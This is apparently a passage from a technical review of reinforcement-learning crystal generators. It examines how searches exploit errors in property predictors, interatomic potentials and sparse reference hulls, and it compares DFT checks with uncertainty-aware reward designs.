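The quantity m measures how unequal the x and y components are. The factor g is the difference between the z component and the average of the other two, divided by 0.01 and capped at 1. The tensor score rises from 0 at q = 0 to its maximum of 1 at q = 0.20.

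These thresholds are easy to meet. If the x and y components are equal, a difference of 0.002 along z earns the full score, although the predictor's average test error is more than 0.08 for each component. If the z component clearly differs, the x and y components can differ by a factor of nine before the score starts to fall. Almost every non-cubic crystal will therefore get the full score for its tensor, so its reward will depend only on its predicted gap. Cubic crystals score zero because the predictor always gives them three equal components.

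The mean reward therefore probably rose from 0.17 to 0.56 because fewer crystals were cubic and the predicted gaps were wider. We can infer little from this rise about how strongly the dielectric response differs between directions. Perfect predictors would not fix this weakness, because it lies in the figure of merit.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the search with a generator that doesn't enforce crystal symmetry, and the results support this reading. The rewards were similar, but only 1.4% of the crystals had the threefold, fourfold or sixfold axis that forces the x and y components to be equal, compared with 50.1% with SPARC's usual generator. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a high reward doesn't guarantee the right symmetry. By their formula, it doesn't even guarantee that the two components are similar.

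They highlight DFT results for four crystals:

| Crystal | Predicted reward | DFT result |
|---|---|---|
| RbGePO₄ | High | Equal x and y components, which differ from z by a factor of about 1.13 |
| ZrTi₂O₆ | High | Equal x and y components, which differ from z by a factor of about 1.18 |
| Blue phosphorus | High | Components of 8.80, 8.79 and 2.54 |
| TeAs | Low, chosen for comparison | Three different components: 15.98, 9.76 and 13.33 |

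DFT gave all four crystals a band gap, between 0.49 and 4.22 eV, and placed them no more than 0.061 eV per atom above the hull. The three high-scoring crystals have equal x and y components, but this is weak evidence for the predictor because their symmetry forces the components to be equal. DFT could have found unequal components only if relaxation had broken the symmetry. The band gaps are more informative, because the gap score is the part of the reward that could be exploited with a metal wrongly predicted to have a gap.

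Blue phosphorus is the most impressive result. Its dielectric response differs between directions by a factor of about 3.5. Other researchers had already proposed this form of phosphorus, but its appearance shows that the search can reach a plausible structure that was absent from the generator's training data.

The supplement gives DFT results for 12 more crystals. Nine have nearly equal x and y components and a different z component, with gaps of 0.72 to 5.47 eV. Symmetry enforces the equality in five of these, but in the other four it is coincidental, and strain or defects could remove it.

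The remaining three show why candidates were rejected. Ti₂TeO₆ lies 0.105 eV per atom above the hull, just over the limit. TeI₂ has three very different components (4.26, 7.43 and 13.44) and failed an extra equality test that Hsu and colleagues used to choose candidates for DFT. A form of SrTiO₃ has almost the same response in every direction (6.39, 6.41 and 6.35), and they write that the reward suppresses such crystals. Under the published formula, however, the DFT values for both TeI₂ and SrTiO₃ would earn the full tensor score.

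These 16 crystals come from a search that scored 3,600 candidates. Hsu and colleagues present the nine additional successes because DFT confirmed them, and they don't state how many calculations they ran in total, so a success rate can't be calculated from these results. Their worked example, Cd₂SnBr₆, has predicted components of 6.2, 6.2 and 4.7. They say they selected it for DFT validation, but it isn't among the 16 results.

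### Predicted solar absorbers that were metals

Hsu and colleagues checked far more crystals in SPARC's other task, designing materials that absorb sunlight efficiently. The predicted maximum efficiency of a solar cell made up 80% of the reward. The other 20% depended on how close the predicted band gap was to 1.3 eV, near the ideal for a simple solar cell. They calculated the efficiency from the band gap, predicted by one model, and the absorption spectrum, predicted by another.

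The mean reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.46. The target region was a predicted gap of 0.8 to 1.9 eV and a predicted efficiency of at least 25%. The share of scored crystals in this region rose from 11% in the first ten rounds to 32% in the last ten.

Of the 576 crystals that met these criteria, only 241 (42%) had a clear gap in DFT. Hsu and colleagues identify the predicted gap as the main source of error. The 42% includes crystals whose gap or efficiency fell outside the target, so it is a generous measure of success. Efficiencies range from 18% to 32% among eight examples that they describe in detail.

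If the 42% rate held in the last ten rounds, at most about 13% of the crystals from those rounds were real semiconductors that the predictors had placed in the target region. The size of the improvement depends on the rate in the first ten rounds. If it was also 42%, the real share rose from about 5% to 13%, the same relative gain as the predictions showed. If all the early candidates were real semiconductors, the share rose only from 11% to 13%, and most of the apparent progress was predictor error. The single figure for all 576 crystals doesn't distinguish between these cases.

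The predicted and calculated absorption spectra also agree closely in the eight detailed examples, with a similarity of up to 0.97 out of 1. Hsu and colleagues take this as support for using the predictor in the search. But all eight come from the 241 crystals that remained semiconductors, so the comparison leaves out the candidates with the most serious errors. Cao and Wang's plots similarly leave out the crystals that failed the stability test.

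### Screening existing and substituted compounds

Two screening studies provide a contrast, because searching a fixed list limits how far a search can exploit a predictor's errors. *Identification of High-Dielectric Constant Compounds from Statistical Design* (Gopakumar, Pal and Wolverton, 2022) searched 11,102 stable non-metals from a public database. Their band gaps had already been calculated with DFT, so only the dielectric constant needed a predictor, and no metal could enter the search through a false prediction.

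Gopakumar and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks on different random subsets of 1,864 known dielectric tensors. The spread of the 2,000 predictions for a compound served as an estimate of uncertainty. They then ranked compounds by expected improvement, the average amount by which the dielectric constant would exceed a threshold, counting any shortfall as zero. For a normal distribution of predictions with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

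σ · [φ(z) + z · Φ(z)], with z = (μ − 100)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and 100 is their threshold.

Expected improvement can favour a compound because its prediction is uncertain. A compound with a mean prediction of 30 and a standard deviation of 50 has an expected improvement of 1.8, while one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 has only 0.08. Many selected compounds should therefore turn out to be ordinary. But each DFT result corrects the predictor where its predictions were least certain, if the researchers add the result to the training data, as Gopakumar and colleagues did between rounds.

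The three rounds required only 17 dielectric calculations in total. Three compounds had dielectric constants of 69 to 101 and band gaps of 2.9 to 5.5 eV, and another four had dielectric constants of 20 to 40 and band gaps of 2.3 to 2.7 eV. These dielectric constants are for the direction with the strongest response, so they are higher than an average over all directions, which is the measure Chen and colleagues used.

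Gopakumar and colleagues also found a serious error in the training data. The database gave beryllium oxide a dielectric constant of 312 and a band gap of 8.2 eV, a product of more than 2,500 eV. The original calculation had probably relaxed the crystal incorrectly, and a new calculation gave a dielectric constant of 4. The team removed the entry before training. If it had stayed, a predictor that learned it accurately could have led a search towards similar oxides because of the error in the reference calculation.

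Riebesell and colleagues had to predict the band gap as well, because most of their candidates were new compounds generated by elemental substitution. They averaged the predictions of ten networks for each property. Of the 2,691 compounds they checked with DFT, 155 (5.8%) had a product of band gap and dielectric constant above 240 eV. Excluding the metals that the gap predictor failed to screen out raises the rate to 7.5%.

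For comparison, Riebesell and colleagues cite two earlier DFT studies that started from crystals with known gaps. Petousis and colleagues found 7 such compounds among 139 (5.0%), and Qu and colleagues found 15 among 441 (3.4%). The difference between 5.8% and 5.0% could easily be chance. Riebesell and colleagues credit both their predictors and their starting crystals, the 1,000 known compounds with the highest products. The predictors' contribution is hard to judge without DFT on a random sample of the substituted compounds.

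They also argue that a trade-off between two properties suits machine learning, because the product of two properties can be exceptional even if neither property is, whereas a predictor has to extrapolate to find a record value of a single property. This is plausible for moderate targets. But for a product of 240 eV, a material with a gap of 4 eV needs a dielectric constant of 60, and fewer than 5% of the compounds in Gopakumar and colleagues' training data exceeded 50. The argument also depends on the predictors being accurate within the range of their data, and MatInvent's dielectric predictor had an R² of only 0.40 on ordinary test crystals.

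Riebesell and colleagues made two of their compounds, CsTaTeO₆ and Bi₂Zr₂O₇. CsTaTeO₆ was the black sample whose measured gap was half the DFT value. Bi₂Zr₂O₇ had a measured gap of 2.27 eV, against 2.96 eV in DFT, and a dielectric constant of 20.5. They consider it to have met their targets. The product of its measured gap and dielectric constant is about 47 eV, higher than silicon dioxide's 31 eV but far below 240 eV.

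These two compounds were chosen partly because they looked easy to make, so they do not test the top-ranked candidates. The atoms in the Bi₂Zr₂O₇ sample also seem to have been disordered, which could partly explain the difference between the measured and calculated band gaps.

### Predicted and verified outcomes

| Study | Crystals checked by DFT | Basis for selection | DFT result |
|---|---|---|---|
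| Cao and Wang | 50 | Highest predicted products after a stability filter | 26 listed as stable, with products of 10.8 to 17.5 eV |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 | High predicted products | Over 95% had a gap above 3.0 eV, about 20% had a dielectric constant above 30, and 17 met all three targets |
| Hsu and colleagues, dielectric task | 16 reported | Mostly high predicted rewards, plus comparison cases | 12 had the intended tensor, and four illustrated other outcomes |
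| Hsu and colleagues, solar task | 576 | Predicted gap of 0.8 to 1.9 eV and efficiency of at least 25% | 241 had a clear gap |
| Gopakumar and colleagues | 17 | Expected improvement | Three had dielectric constants of 69 to 101, and four had 20 to 40 |
| Riebesell and colleagues | 2,691 | High predicted products | 2,067 had a gap above 0.1 eV, and 155 had a product above 240 eV |

None of these studies demonstrates reward hacking in the strict sense, where the predicted value rises but the DFT value does not. Showing this requires DFT values from before and after the search. Only Chen and colleagues report both for a dielectric figure of merit, and their DFT value rose too.

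The results show that searches can select large numbers of overrated crystals. The strongest evidence comes from the two largest checks of generated designs, in which most of SPARC's solar candidates had no clear gap and about 80% of the MatInvent insulators missed the target dielectric constant. MatInvent's gap predictions agreed well with DFT but its dielectric predictions did not, while in SPARC's solar task the gap predictions were the main problem.

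It is harder to tell how much of this came from training the generator on predicted scores. Selecting crystals by predicted value favours overrated ones, even from a fixed list, and 23% of the compounds that Riebesell and colleagues checked were metallic or nearly metallic. The 58% in the solar task is much higher, but the two studies used different predictors, candidates and gap requirements, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause of the difference.

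Hsu and colleagues may already have the data to investigate this. According to their percentages, about 16 crystals from the first ten rounds of the solar task and 89 from the last ten were in the target region. If the share of real semiconductors was much lower in the later group, the search had probably moved towards the gap predictor's errors. Sixteen crystals would give only a rough estimate of the earlier share, but the comparison might not need any new DFT calculations.

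## Stability rewards exploited through energy models and sparse reference data

Most design loops use predicted stability only to filter candidates, but some searches use it as the reward. Errors in the learned energy model or gaps in the list of competing phases can make that reward wrong.

### From a predicted energy to a stability score

The formula for a crystal's energy above the hull is

E_hull = e − min Σ wᵢeᵢ

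Here e is the energy per atom that the potential predicts for the relaxed crystal, eᵢ is the energy per atom of known phase i, and wᵢ is the share of the atoms in that phase. The minimum runs over all mixtures with the crystal's composition.

A crystal can look too stable because the potential underestimates its energy, or because the reference data lack a competing phase that would make it unstable. Missing phases can only make a candidate look more stable, since adding a phase can lower the minimum energy of the competing phases but never raise it. The effect can be large. In the *Matbench Discovery* test set, about 33,000 compounds lie on or below the Materials Project hull, but only around 20,000 remain on the hull after the test compounds are added to it.

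Potentials also differ greatly in accuracy. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested 14 of them on about 1.45 million ordered alloys, using a DFT database that none had trained on. They counted a structure as stable if it was within 0.025 eV per atom of the hull. Of the structures that the potential UMA predicted to be stable, 84% were stable in the database, compared with 31% for CHGNet, an older potential. On the more varied compounds in *Matbench Discovery*, 51% of CHGNet's predictions of stability were correct. A search that uses CHGNet as its reward therefore has many more false positives to find than one that uses UMA.

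Errors in the reference phases can also mislead a search. Hart and Pursley found that UMA and two other potentials each assigned the lowest energy for at least one element to a structure that was not a sound crystal. Such an error shifts the formation energy of every compound that contains the element. If the reference energy is too low, those compounds look less stable than they are, so a search would tend to miss them.

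### Five versions of a stability reward

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* gives the most detailed record of a search exploiting a stability reward. Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned the generator OMatG to produce new, stable crystals, and named the final version OMatGRPO. UMA relaxed each crystal and supplied its energy. OMatG moves atoms into place gradually but picks each atom's element in a single random draw. The training directly adjusted the probabilities of those draws.

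Training compared crystals in groups of 16 that started from the same random noise. A crystal with reward r received an advantage of

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Each update made crystals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The first two rewards were poor measures of stability. One favoured crystals whose structures changed little during relaxation, and the generator produced such crystals with implausible energies. The other favoured a low formation energy. After 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine had risen from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy was −2.31 eV per atom, which indicates strong bonding, but the median crystal was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull because more stable combinations of the same elements exist. The generated crystals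 included Cs₂LiYbF₆, from a family that Cao and Wang's search also favoured.

The third reward used the energy above the hull (E_hull) and rose without limit as crystals fell further below the hull. The highest reward in each group therefore went to the crystal with the lowest predicted E_hull, even if the prediction was absurd. The generator moved to lithium–oxygen compositions that UMA placed far below the hull. Prakash and colleagues then gave every crystal on or below the hull the same stability score. The final reward also penalises crystals predicted to be more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, since a prediction that low probably means that the potential has failed.

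After this change, a search could still score well by finding compositions with few known competitors. The fourth reward, which also included a geometry term, led to binary compounds of oxygen and fluorine. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59% over 750 rounds, and the median number of reference phases near the hull fell to three.

In this run, Prakash and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the choice of elements, but the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. The penalty had only a tenth of the weight used in the final version, so a stronger one might have done better. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that anchoring to a pretrained generator does little against crystals that are already plausible under the generator.

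The next repair, abstention, set a crystal's advantage to zero and left it out of the group average if its chemical system had fewer than 12 reference phases within 0.001 eV per atom of the hull. The fluorine share fell to 7%, and oxides rich in copper and silver replaced the oxygen–fluorine compounds.

The fifth exploit arose from abstention. Training made poor crystals on well-referenced hulls less likely, but it never penalised crystals that received an abstention. The share of crystals receiving one rose from 19% to 58%, and almost all of the increase came from single-element crystals.

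### Single elements counted as new materials

The atoms in many metals can pack in several ways with nearly the same energy. A generator can therefore stack a familiar metal's atoms differently and easily stay within 0.1 eV per atom of the known form. If no database entry matches the new packing, the crystal also counts as novel. One generated crystal was magnesium in a face-centred cubic packing instead of its usual hexagonal one.

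Prakash and colleagues measured success with LeMat-GenBench, a public benchmark that scores 2,500 crystals from each generator. A crystal counts as a discovery if at least two of three potentials predict that it is metastable (no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull) and if it is unique within the batch and absent from a reference set of about 5.3 million structures. Single-element crystals pass all of these tests, and they made up 53.5% of the apparent discoveries from the run with abstention. The evaluation code of MatterGen, another crystal generator, has the same gap and classified 16 of the first 20 such crystals as stable, unique and novel.

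Reinforcement learning creates this problem even if the pretrained generator doesn't have it. In samples of 1,000 crystals from a second version of OMatG, pretrained on the much larger Alexandria database, the number of single-element crystals among the apparent discoveries rose from 0 before reinforcement learning to 104 after it. For the original generator, comparing 32 crystals at a time instead of 16, with the same total number of crystals, raised the count from 253 to 307 per 1,000.

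The final repair gives every single-element crystal the minimum stability score. The table shows the effect of the repairs, with the last column calculated from the published percentages. Chemeleon2 is a different generator that other researchers had already fine-tuned for stability and novelty.

| Generator | Apparent discoveries in 2,500 | Single elements | Compounds | Discoveries on well-referenced hulls |
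|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained OMatG | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 | 263 |
| Abstention without the single-element penalty | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 | 344 |
| Penalty for every sparse hull | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | 840 | 811 |
| OMatGRPO, with all guards | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 | 871 |
| Chemeleon2 | 915 (36.6%) | 9 | 906 | 843 |

The exploit nearly tripled the benchmark score but increased the number of compounds by only a third. Adding the guards then raised the number of compounds to more than three times its original level. On convex hulls with ample reference data, however, OMatGRPO's lead over Chemeleon2 is small.

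Whether a reward can be exploited also depends on the generator. When Prakash and colleagues used Chemeleon2's reward to train OMatG, single elements made up 4.1% of the apparent discoveries, or 7.5% without relaxation before scoring, compared with 1.0% in Chemeleon2's own results. Chemeleon2 chooses elements with a fixed decoder that was trained on known crystals and rarely produces single-element ones, so its reward was designed without a rule against them.

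### What the remaining discoveries are

The 45.5% yield is based on a generous definition of stability. Only seven of the 2,500 OMatGRPO crystals were new, unique and strictly stable, compared with eight from the pretrained generator. Reinforcement learning therefore produced many more crystals slightly above the hull, but did not increase the number on or below it.

Ranking crystals by stability score did much better by the strict measure. Prakash and colleagues generated 47,795 crystals with the pretrained model, about as many as were scored during training, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Of these, 72 were new, unique and strictly stable. Most of the others were already known, so the yield by the looser definition was only 7.7%.

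The reward may explain this difference. Moving a crystal from 0.1 eV per atom above the hull down to the hull adds only 0.1 to its reward, while being both novel and unique adds 1. A search can therefore gain more by finding an unfamiliar crystal that is nearly stable than by making a familiar one fully stable.

The average formation energy also changed, rising from −0.733 to −0.055 eV per atom, so the elements in the new crystals bind to one another only slightly more strongly than to themselves. These crystals include HgK₁₉, which is 95% potassium, and Nd₈TmY, which mixes three chemically similar metals. Such alloys usually lie near the hull because replacing a few atoms, or swapping one metal for a similar one, raises the energy only slightly. They are real compositions rather than prediction errors, but some of them resemble the single-element exploit with a few foreign atoms added. A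 designer looking for an insulator would have little use for them, because mixtures of metals are almost always metallic.

The guards also didn't protect everything. The share of crystals that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%.

### Separating energy errors from missing references

If UMA's energies were wrong, a better potential would close the exploit. If they were right, the fault lies in the reference data or in the definition of success. Prakash and colleagues ran DFT on 88 crystals from different stages of the work, including some from the exploits:

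| Crystal | Energy above the hull by UMA (eV per atom) | Energy above the hull by DFT (eV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| F₁₁O₃ | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| F₁₇O₃ | 0.073 | 0.086 |
| Copper, 12 atoms per cell | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Strontium, 16 atoms per cell | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Lithium, 3 atoms per cell | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Rubidium, 6 atoms per cell | 0.061 | 0.186 |

UMA's predictions for the two oxygen–fluorine compounds were nearly right. The compounds scored well because the reference set contains few entries that could be more stable. Oxygen and fluorine also react only weakly with each other, so these crystals may be little more than frozen mixtures of the two elements' molecules, which would have energies close to those of the separate elements.

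DFT also confirmed that six of the seven single-element crystals in the sample were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. A more complete hull wouldn't help here either, because it already includes the stable form of copper, and the repacked version has almost the same energy. The problem is that the definition of success counts a new packing of copper as a new material.

Rubidium is the exception, and other potentials also have trouble with similar elements. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) tested five potentials, not including UMA, on single elements and found significantly worse volume predictions for alkali and alkaline-earth metals than for transition metals. A search that repacks single elements could therefore also find some real energy errors.

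The lithium–oxygen exploit is harder to classify. Prakash and colleagues attribute it in one place to both the energy model and the lack of competing phases, and in another to the second cause alone. None of the 88 DFT calculations was for a lithium–oxygen crystal, so the contribution of each cause remains unmeasured. Errors in UMA's energies probably account for a large part of the exploit. If those energies were correct, crystals far below the hull would be more stable than every known alternative and would count as major discoveries. Missing phases can make an ordinary crystal look competitive, but they can't explain why its energy is far lower than that of every phase present.

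On well-referenced hulls, DFT and UMA agreed about metastability for 63 of 67 crystals. The agreement on Co₁₀Ho means little, because UMA placed it 0.101 eV per atom above the hull, just outside the limit, while DFT placed it at 0.283. Excluding that crystal, DFT confirmed 62 of 66 claims of metastability. The mean absolute difference in hull distance was 0.016 eV per atom, and the DFT values were 0.010 higher on average. Higher DFT values are expected if the search favours crystals whose energies UMA underestimates, but the effect is small.

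Of the four disagreements, Cu₂S₄Sn₂ and LuPr₂Sm₅ only just crossed the limit in DFT. The other two disagreements were larger, with Mg₂Yb₄ moving from −0.012 to 0.155 eV per atom and RbO₂F₃ from 0.079 to 0.190. DFT also contradicted UMA on the only other ytterbium compound in the sample, Ge₁₄Yb₆. Prakash and colleagues note that the databases behind the reference hull treat ytterbium's electrons differently. That difference could have contributed to the ytterbium-rich crystals in the formation-energy run, but nobody has tested this.

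On sparse hulls, DFT agreed with UMA for 19 of 21 crystals, but this can't establish that they are stable. The DFT hull lacks the same competing phases, so it would be misleading in the same way. Settling these cases would require identifying the missing phases and calculating their energies.

### A search that found errors in every potential

Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of energy error in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, a study of crystal structure prediction. They used 12 potentials to search for the most stable structures of several inorganic compounds. Each search started with 100 random structures and ran for 100 generations, combining or altering structures in each generation and relaxing them with the potential. They kept each compound's composition fixed and checked the results against its known structure.

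Most potentials found the correct structure for most compounds, but all 12 failed for silver perchlorate, AgClO₄. In the accepted structure, each chlorine atom bonds to four oxygen atoms. The searches instead found structures containing separate oxygen molecules, which the potentials predicted to be far more stable. Eleven potentials placed these structures 0.16 to 0.22 eV per atom below the accepted one, and the twelfth placed them about 10 eV per atom below. Marcial and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples with molecular oxygen inside solids.

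Sparse reference data can't explain this result, because the searches compared structures of the same composition and the correct one was known. The shared failure also weakens the common safeguard of voting among several potentials, which LeMat-GenBench does with three. Potentials with similar gaps in their training data can produce the same wrong answer. The same kind of error might have contributed to the lithium–oxygen exploit. Marcial and colleagues didn't test UMA, but they tested eSEN, a potential with the same underlying architecture.

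### Adversarial tests of CHGNet

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, deliberately searched for weaknesses in the CHGNet potential using six strategies, including random sampling, evenly spread sampling and language models given the results of earlier attempts. Each strategy proposed a set of features, such as the number of elements, the highest atomic number and the volume per atom. The software then looked up the closest real material in a database and compared CHGNet's stored prediction for it with DFT.

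The tests identified 21 materials that are stable according to DFT but not according to CHGNet. Many contain heavy or rare elements that are scarce in CHGNet's training data. They include TlBiSe₂, a well-studied material that conducts electricity on its surface but not in its interior, and Cs₂KTlBr₆, a candidate for lead-free solar cells. Several others contain actinides such as plutonium, thorium or uranium.

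Most of these errors are false negatives, in which CHGNet wrongly rejects a good material. A search rewarded for stability would avoid those materials and miss discoveries. It would exploit false positives, so the ones that Hart and Pursley measured are more relevant to reward hacking.

Failures were also easy to find, because 93.2% of the materials in the database counted as failures, so the search strategies can be compared only by the variety of failures they found. With 200 attempts each, evenly spread sampling found 138 different materials, random sampling 123, and the language models between 5 and 30. The language models concentrated on heavy elements and found 36 wrongly rejected materials that the simpler strategies missed.

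The high failure rate is doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty report that CHGNet identifies only 7% of stable materials, but *Matbench Discovery*, the source of their data, gives 76%, and Hart and Pursley found 84% for alloys. Basu and Chakraborty also list prediction errors that reach 10 eV per atom for a copper–zinc alloy, while the average error in *Matbench Discovery* is 0.063 eV per atom. A gap this large suggests a problem in the comparison, such as energies measured from different zero points.

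They also ran new DFT calculations on 20 wrongly rejected materials, placing the atoms at artificial positions rather than in the real crystal structures to avoid accidental symmetry. For the 18 materials where they could compare forces directly, the DFT forces were a median of 11.6 times larger than CHGNet's. CHGNet can therefore badly underestimate forces in highly distorted structures, which could matter when it relaxes a poor structure from a generator. The result doesn't show that CHGNet is inaccurate for the relaxed crystals. The selection also excluded elements heavier than barium, so the calculations didn't cover the thallium and actinide compounds.

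### When one objective collapses

Stability is rarely the only objective, and training can improve one objective at the expense of another. Yao and colleagues call this problem "reward hacking" in *CRYSTAL*, a 2026 workshop paper. They report that when reinforcement learning constrains only one or two objectives, another can collapse during training. This can happen even if every prediction is correct, because the score is incomplete.

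Removing a diversity bonus from OMatGRPO's reward had a similar effect. The variety of elements in the generated crystals, measured by Shannon entropy, fell to about 1.7, but stayed at 3 or above in runs with the bonus. Prakash and colleagues classify this as a collapse rather than an exploit.

To remedy this, Yao and colleagues multiply scores for stability, diversity, novelty and validity. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1, and a crystal gets 1 on three of them and 0.1 on the fourth. Adding gives 3.1 out of 4, which still looks good, while multiplying gives 0.1. Cao and Wang's product offers less protection because its factors have no upper limit.

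*CRYSTAL* reports a score of 25.1 for stable, unique and novel crystals among 1,000 generated materials. Multiplying the objectives' scores can keep a search from neglecting any one of them, but it can't correct an objective that accepts the wrong crystals. A repacked metal could score well on stability, novelty and validity, and a varied set of such packings could also score well on diversity, so the product would still be high.

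## Building caution into the reward

A designer can make the reward depend on how trustworthy each prediction is, since multiplying several objectives doesn't help if the predictions are wrong. The reward can subtract a penalty for uncertainty, be zero for crystals unlike the training data, or stop rising once the predicted property value is good enough. Another option is to train the predictor to give unfamiliar crystals low scores.

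No crystal-design study seems to have run a search with an uncertainty penalty in its reward, so most of the evidence on these methods comes from drug-like molecules and general optimisation benchmarks. Capped rewards are the exception, since SPARC and MatInvent both use them.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest cautious score is

score = μ − kσ

where μ is the predicted value, σ is its estimated uncertainty, and k determines how much uncertainty costs. Setting k to zero gives the ordinary score.

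The usual way to estimate σ is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Such an ensemble typically has three to eight models, according to the review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026). The models differ in their random starting weights or in which part of the data they learn from. If N models make the predictions f₁ to f_N, then μ is the average prediction and the spread is

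σ = √[(1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − μ)²]

Suppose five models predict the product of band gap and dielectric constant, in eV, for three crystals:

| Crystal | Five predictions | μ | σ | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fluoride | 15.8, 15.8, 16.0, 16.1, 16.3 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Somewhat unusual crystal | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 19.0 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| Very unusual crystal | 15, 18, 19, 23, 25 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.3 |

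Without a penalty, the very unusual crystal ranks first, although one model rates it below the fluoride. The somewhat unusual crystal ranks first with k = 1, and the fluoride does with k = 3. If the somewhat unusual crystal's true value is 19, the stronger penalty has caused the search to miss the best of the three materials. As k rises further, the predicted values hardly matter, and the search returns the crystals on which the models agree most closely, which are usually those most like the training data.

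The right k also depends on how many candidates are searched. In the earlier pool of 1,000 candidates, ten had errors with σ = 6 and the rest had σ = 1. The highest predictions in the two groups averaged 9.7 and 7.2 above the mean, so a penalty with k = 0.5 would make them equal. With 100,000 candidates, the highest predictions average 20.5 and 9.8 above the mean, and k has to be about 2.1 to do the same. A value that worked in a small trial can therefore be too low for a full search, even if σ is exactly right. Smith and Winkler's correction avoids this problem because it shrinks each prediction in proportion to its excess over the mean, but it requires knowing how widely the true values vary.

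If separate ensembles predict the gap E and the dielectric constant ε, the designer has to combine their spreads. For independent errors, the spread of the product is

σ = √(ε²σ_E² + E²σ_ε² + σ_E²σ_ε²)

If a crystal has a gap of 3 ± 0.3 eV and a dielectric constant of 30 ± 3, the product of the two is 90 eV with an uncertainty of about 13 eV, or 14%, compared with 10% for each property.

*Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025), a study of image generation, gives zero reward when the spread exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the linear penalty with a reciprocal one, so the score shrinks smoothly as uncertainty grows.

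*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) uses a reward equal to the probability that a molecule's property exceeds a chosen threshold, assuming a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the prediction. For several properties, the reward is the product of their probabilities. This penalises uncertainty only when the prediction is above the threshold. With a threshold of 10, a molecule predicted at 12 scores 0.98 if σ is 1 and 0.69 if σ is 4. A molecule predicted at 8 scores 0.02 if σ is 1 and 0.31 if σ is 4. Early in a search, when few candidates reach the threshold, such a reward could favour the molecules with the least reliable predictions.

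### When the models agree on an error

An ensemble's spread measures disagreement, which can be small even when the error is large. Models trained on the same data lack the same examples, so they may all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar crystal. The review of active learning for interatomic potentials reports that in several recent comparisons, the spread tracked the true error only weakly and unreliably. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, also warn that ensembles can give less reliable uncertainties than Gaussian processes. However, Gaussian processes are too slow for large datasets because their computing time grows with the cube of the dataset's size.

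The spread can be especially small when all the models start from the same pretrained network. Chtchelkatchev, Magnitskaya and Ryltsev (2026) adapted a general-purpose interatomic potential to compounds of calcium, iron and nickel under pressure in *Adaptive fine-tuning of foundation models for crystal structure prediction*. They tried to build an ensemble by randomly resetting the final part of the network before each round of fine-tuning. The spread in predicted energy stayed below 0.001 eV per atom, while the average test error was about 0.011 eV per atom. With k = 1, a penalty based on this ensemble would deduct less than a tenth of the average error.

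Chtchelkatchev and colleagues used the disagreement between two potentials of different design, instead of the ensemble spread, to choose which structures to check with DFT. Retraining on the structures where the two disagreed removed false low-energy structures from the search, although average accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that different architectures make a more useful ensemble than copies of one network. However, both potentials learned from the same DFT data, so they could still share errors caused by missing examples.

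The silver perchlorate search by Marcial and colleagues shows that separately developed potentials can make similar errors. Eleven of the twelve potentials had errors between 0.16 and 0.22 eV per atom, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03, so a penalty of k times the standard deviation would need a k above 5 to cancel them. In the table above, a k of 3 was already enough to reject a good new material. Including the twelfth potential, which was wrong by about 10 eV per atom, would raise the standard deviation to about 2.7 and expose the problem, but only because that one model failed so badly.

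Averaging an ensemble without penalizing disagreement doesn't remove shared errors either. Riebesell and colleagues trained their ten band-gap networks on the same 319,601 examples from different random starting weights, yet 23% of the compounds that reached DFT were metallic or nearly metallic. A penalty would have moved many of these compounds down the ranking if the networks disagreed about them, but would have made almost no difference if they agreed.

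An ensemble designed for the purpose can do better. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) built one to represent the errors that remain because a model is too simple to fit its data. Across 13 crystal structures, the spread of its predictions was on average about the same size as the actual error in formation energy and about twice the error in volume. These results are encouraging, but the 13 structures were not chosen for their favourable predictions. A search would favour crystals where the error is large and the spread is small.

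### Rewarding only familiar candidates

A reward can also depend directly on similarity to the training data. The designer defines each predictor's applicability domain, the region in which they trust its predictions, and sets the reward to zero outside it. DyRAMO, a method by Yoshizawa and colleagues, does this for several predictors at once.

DyRAMO describes each molecule by 2,048 structural features, each either present or absent. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two molecules that share 30 features out of a combined 50 have a similarity of 0.6. For each predictor i, DyRAMO finds the candidate's highest similarity to any training molecule, sᵢ, and compares it with a threshold ρᵢ. The reward is

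(v₁^w₁ · v₂^w₂ · … · vₙ^wₙ)^(1/(w₁ + … + wₙ)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise

where vᵢ is the predicted property rescaled to between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight.

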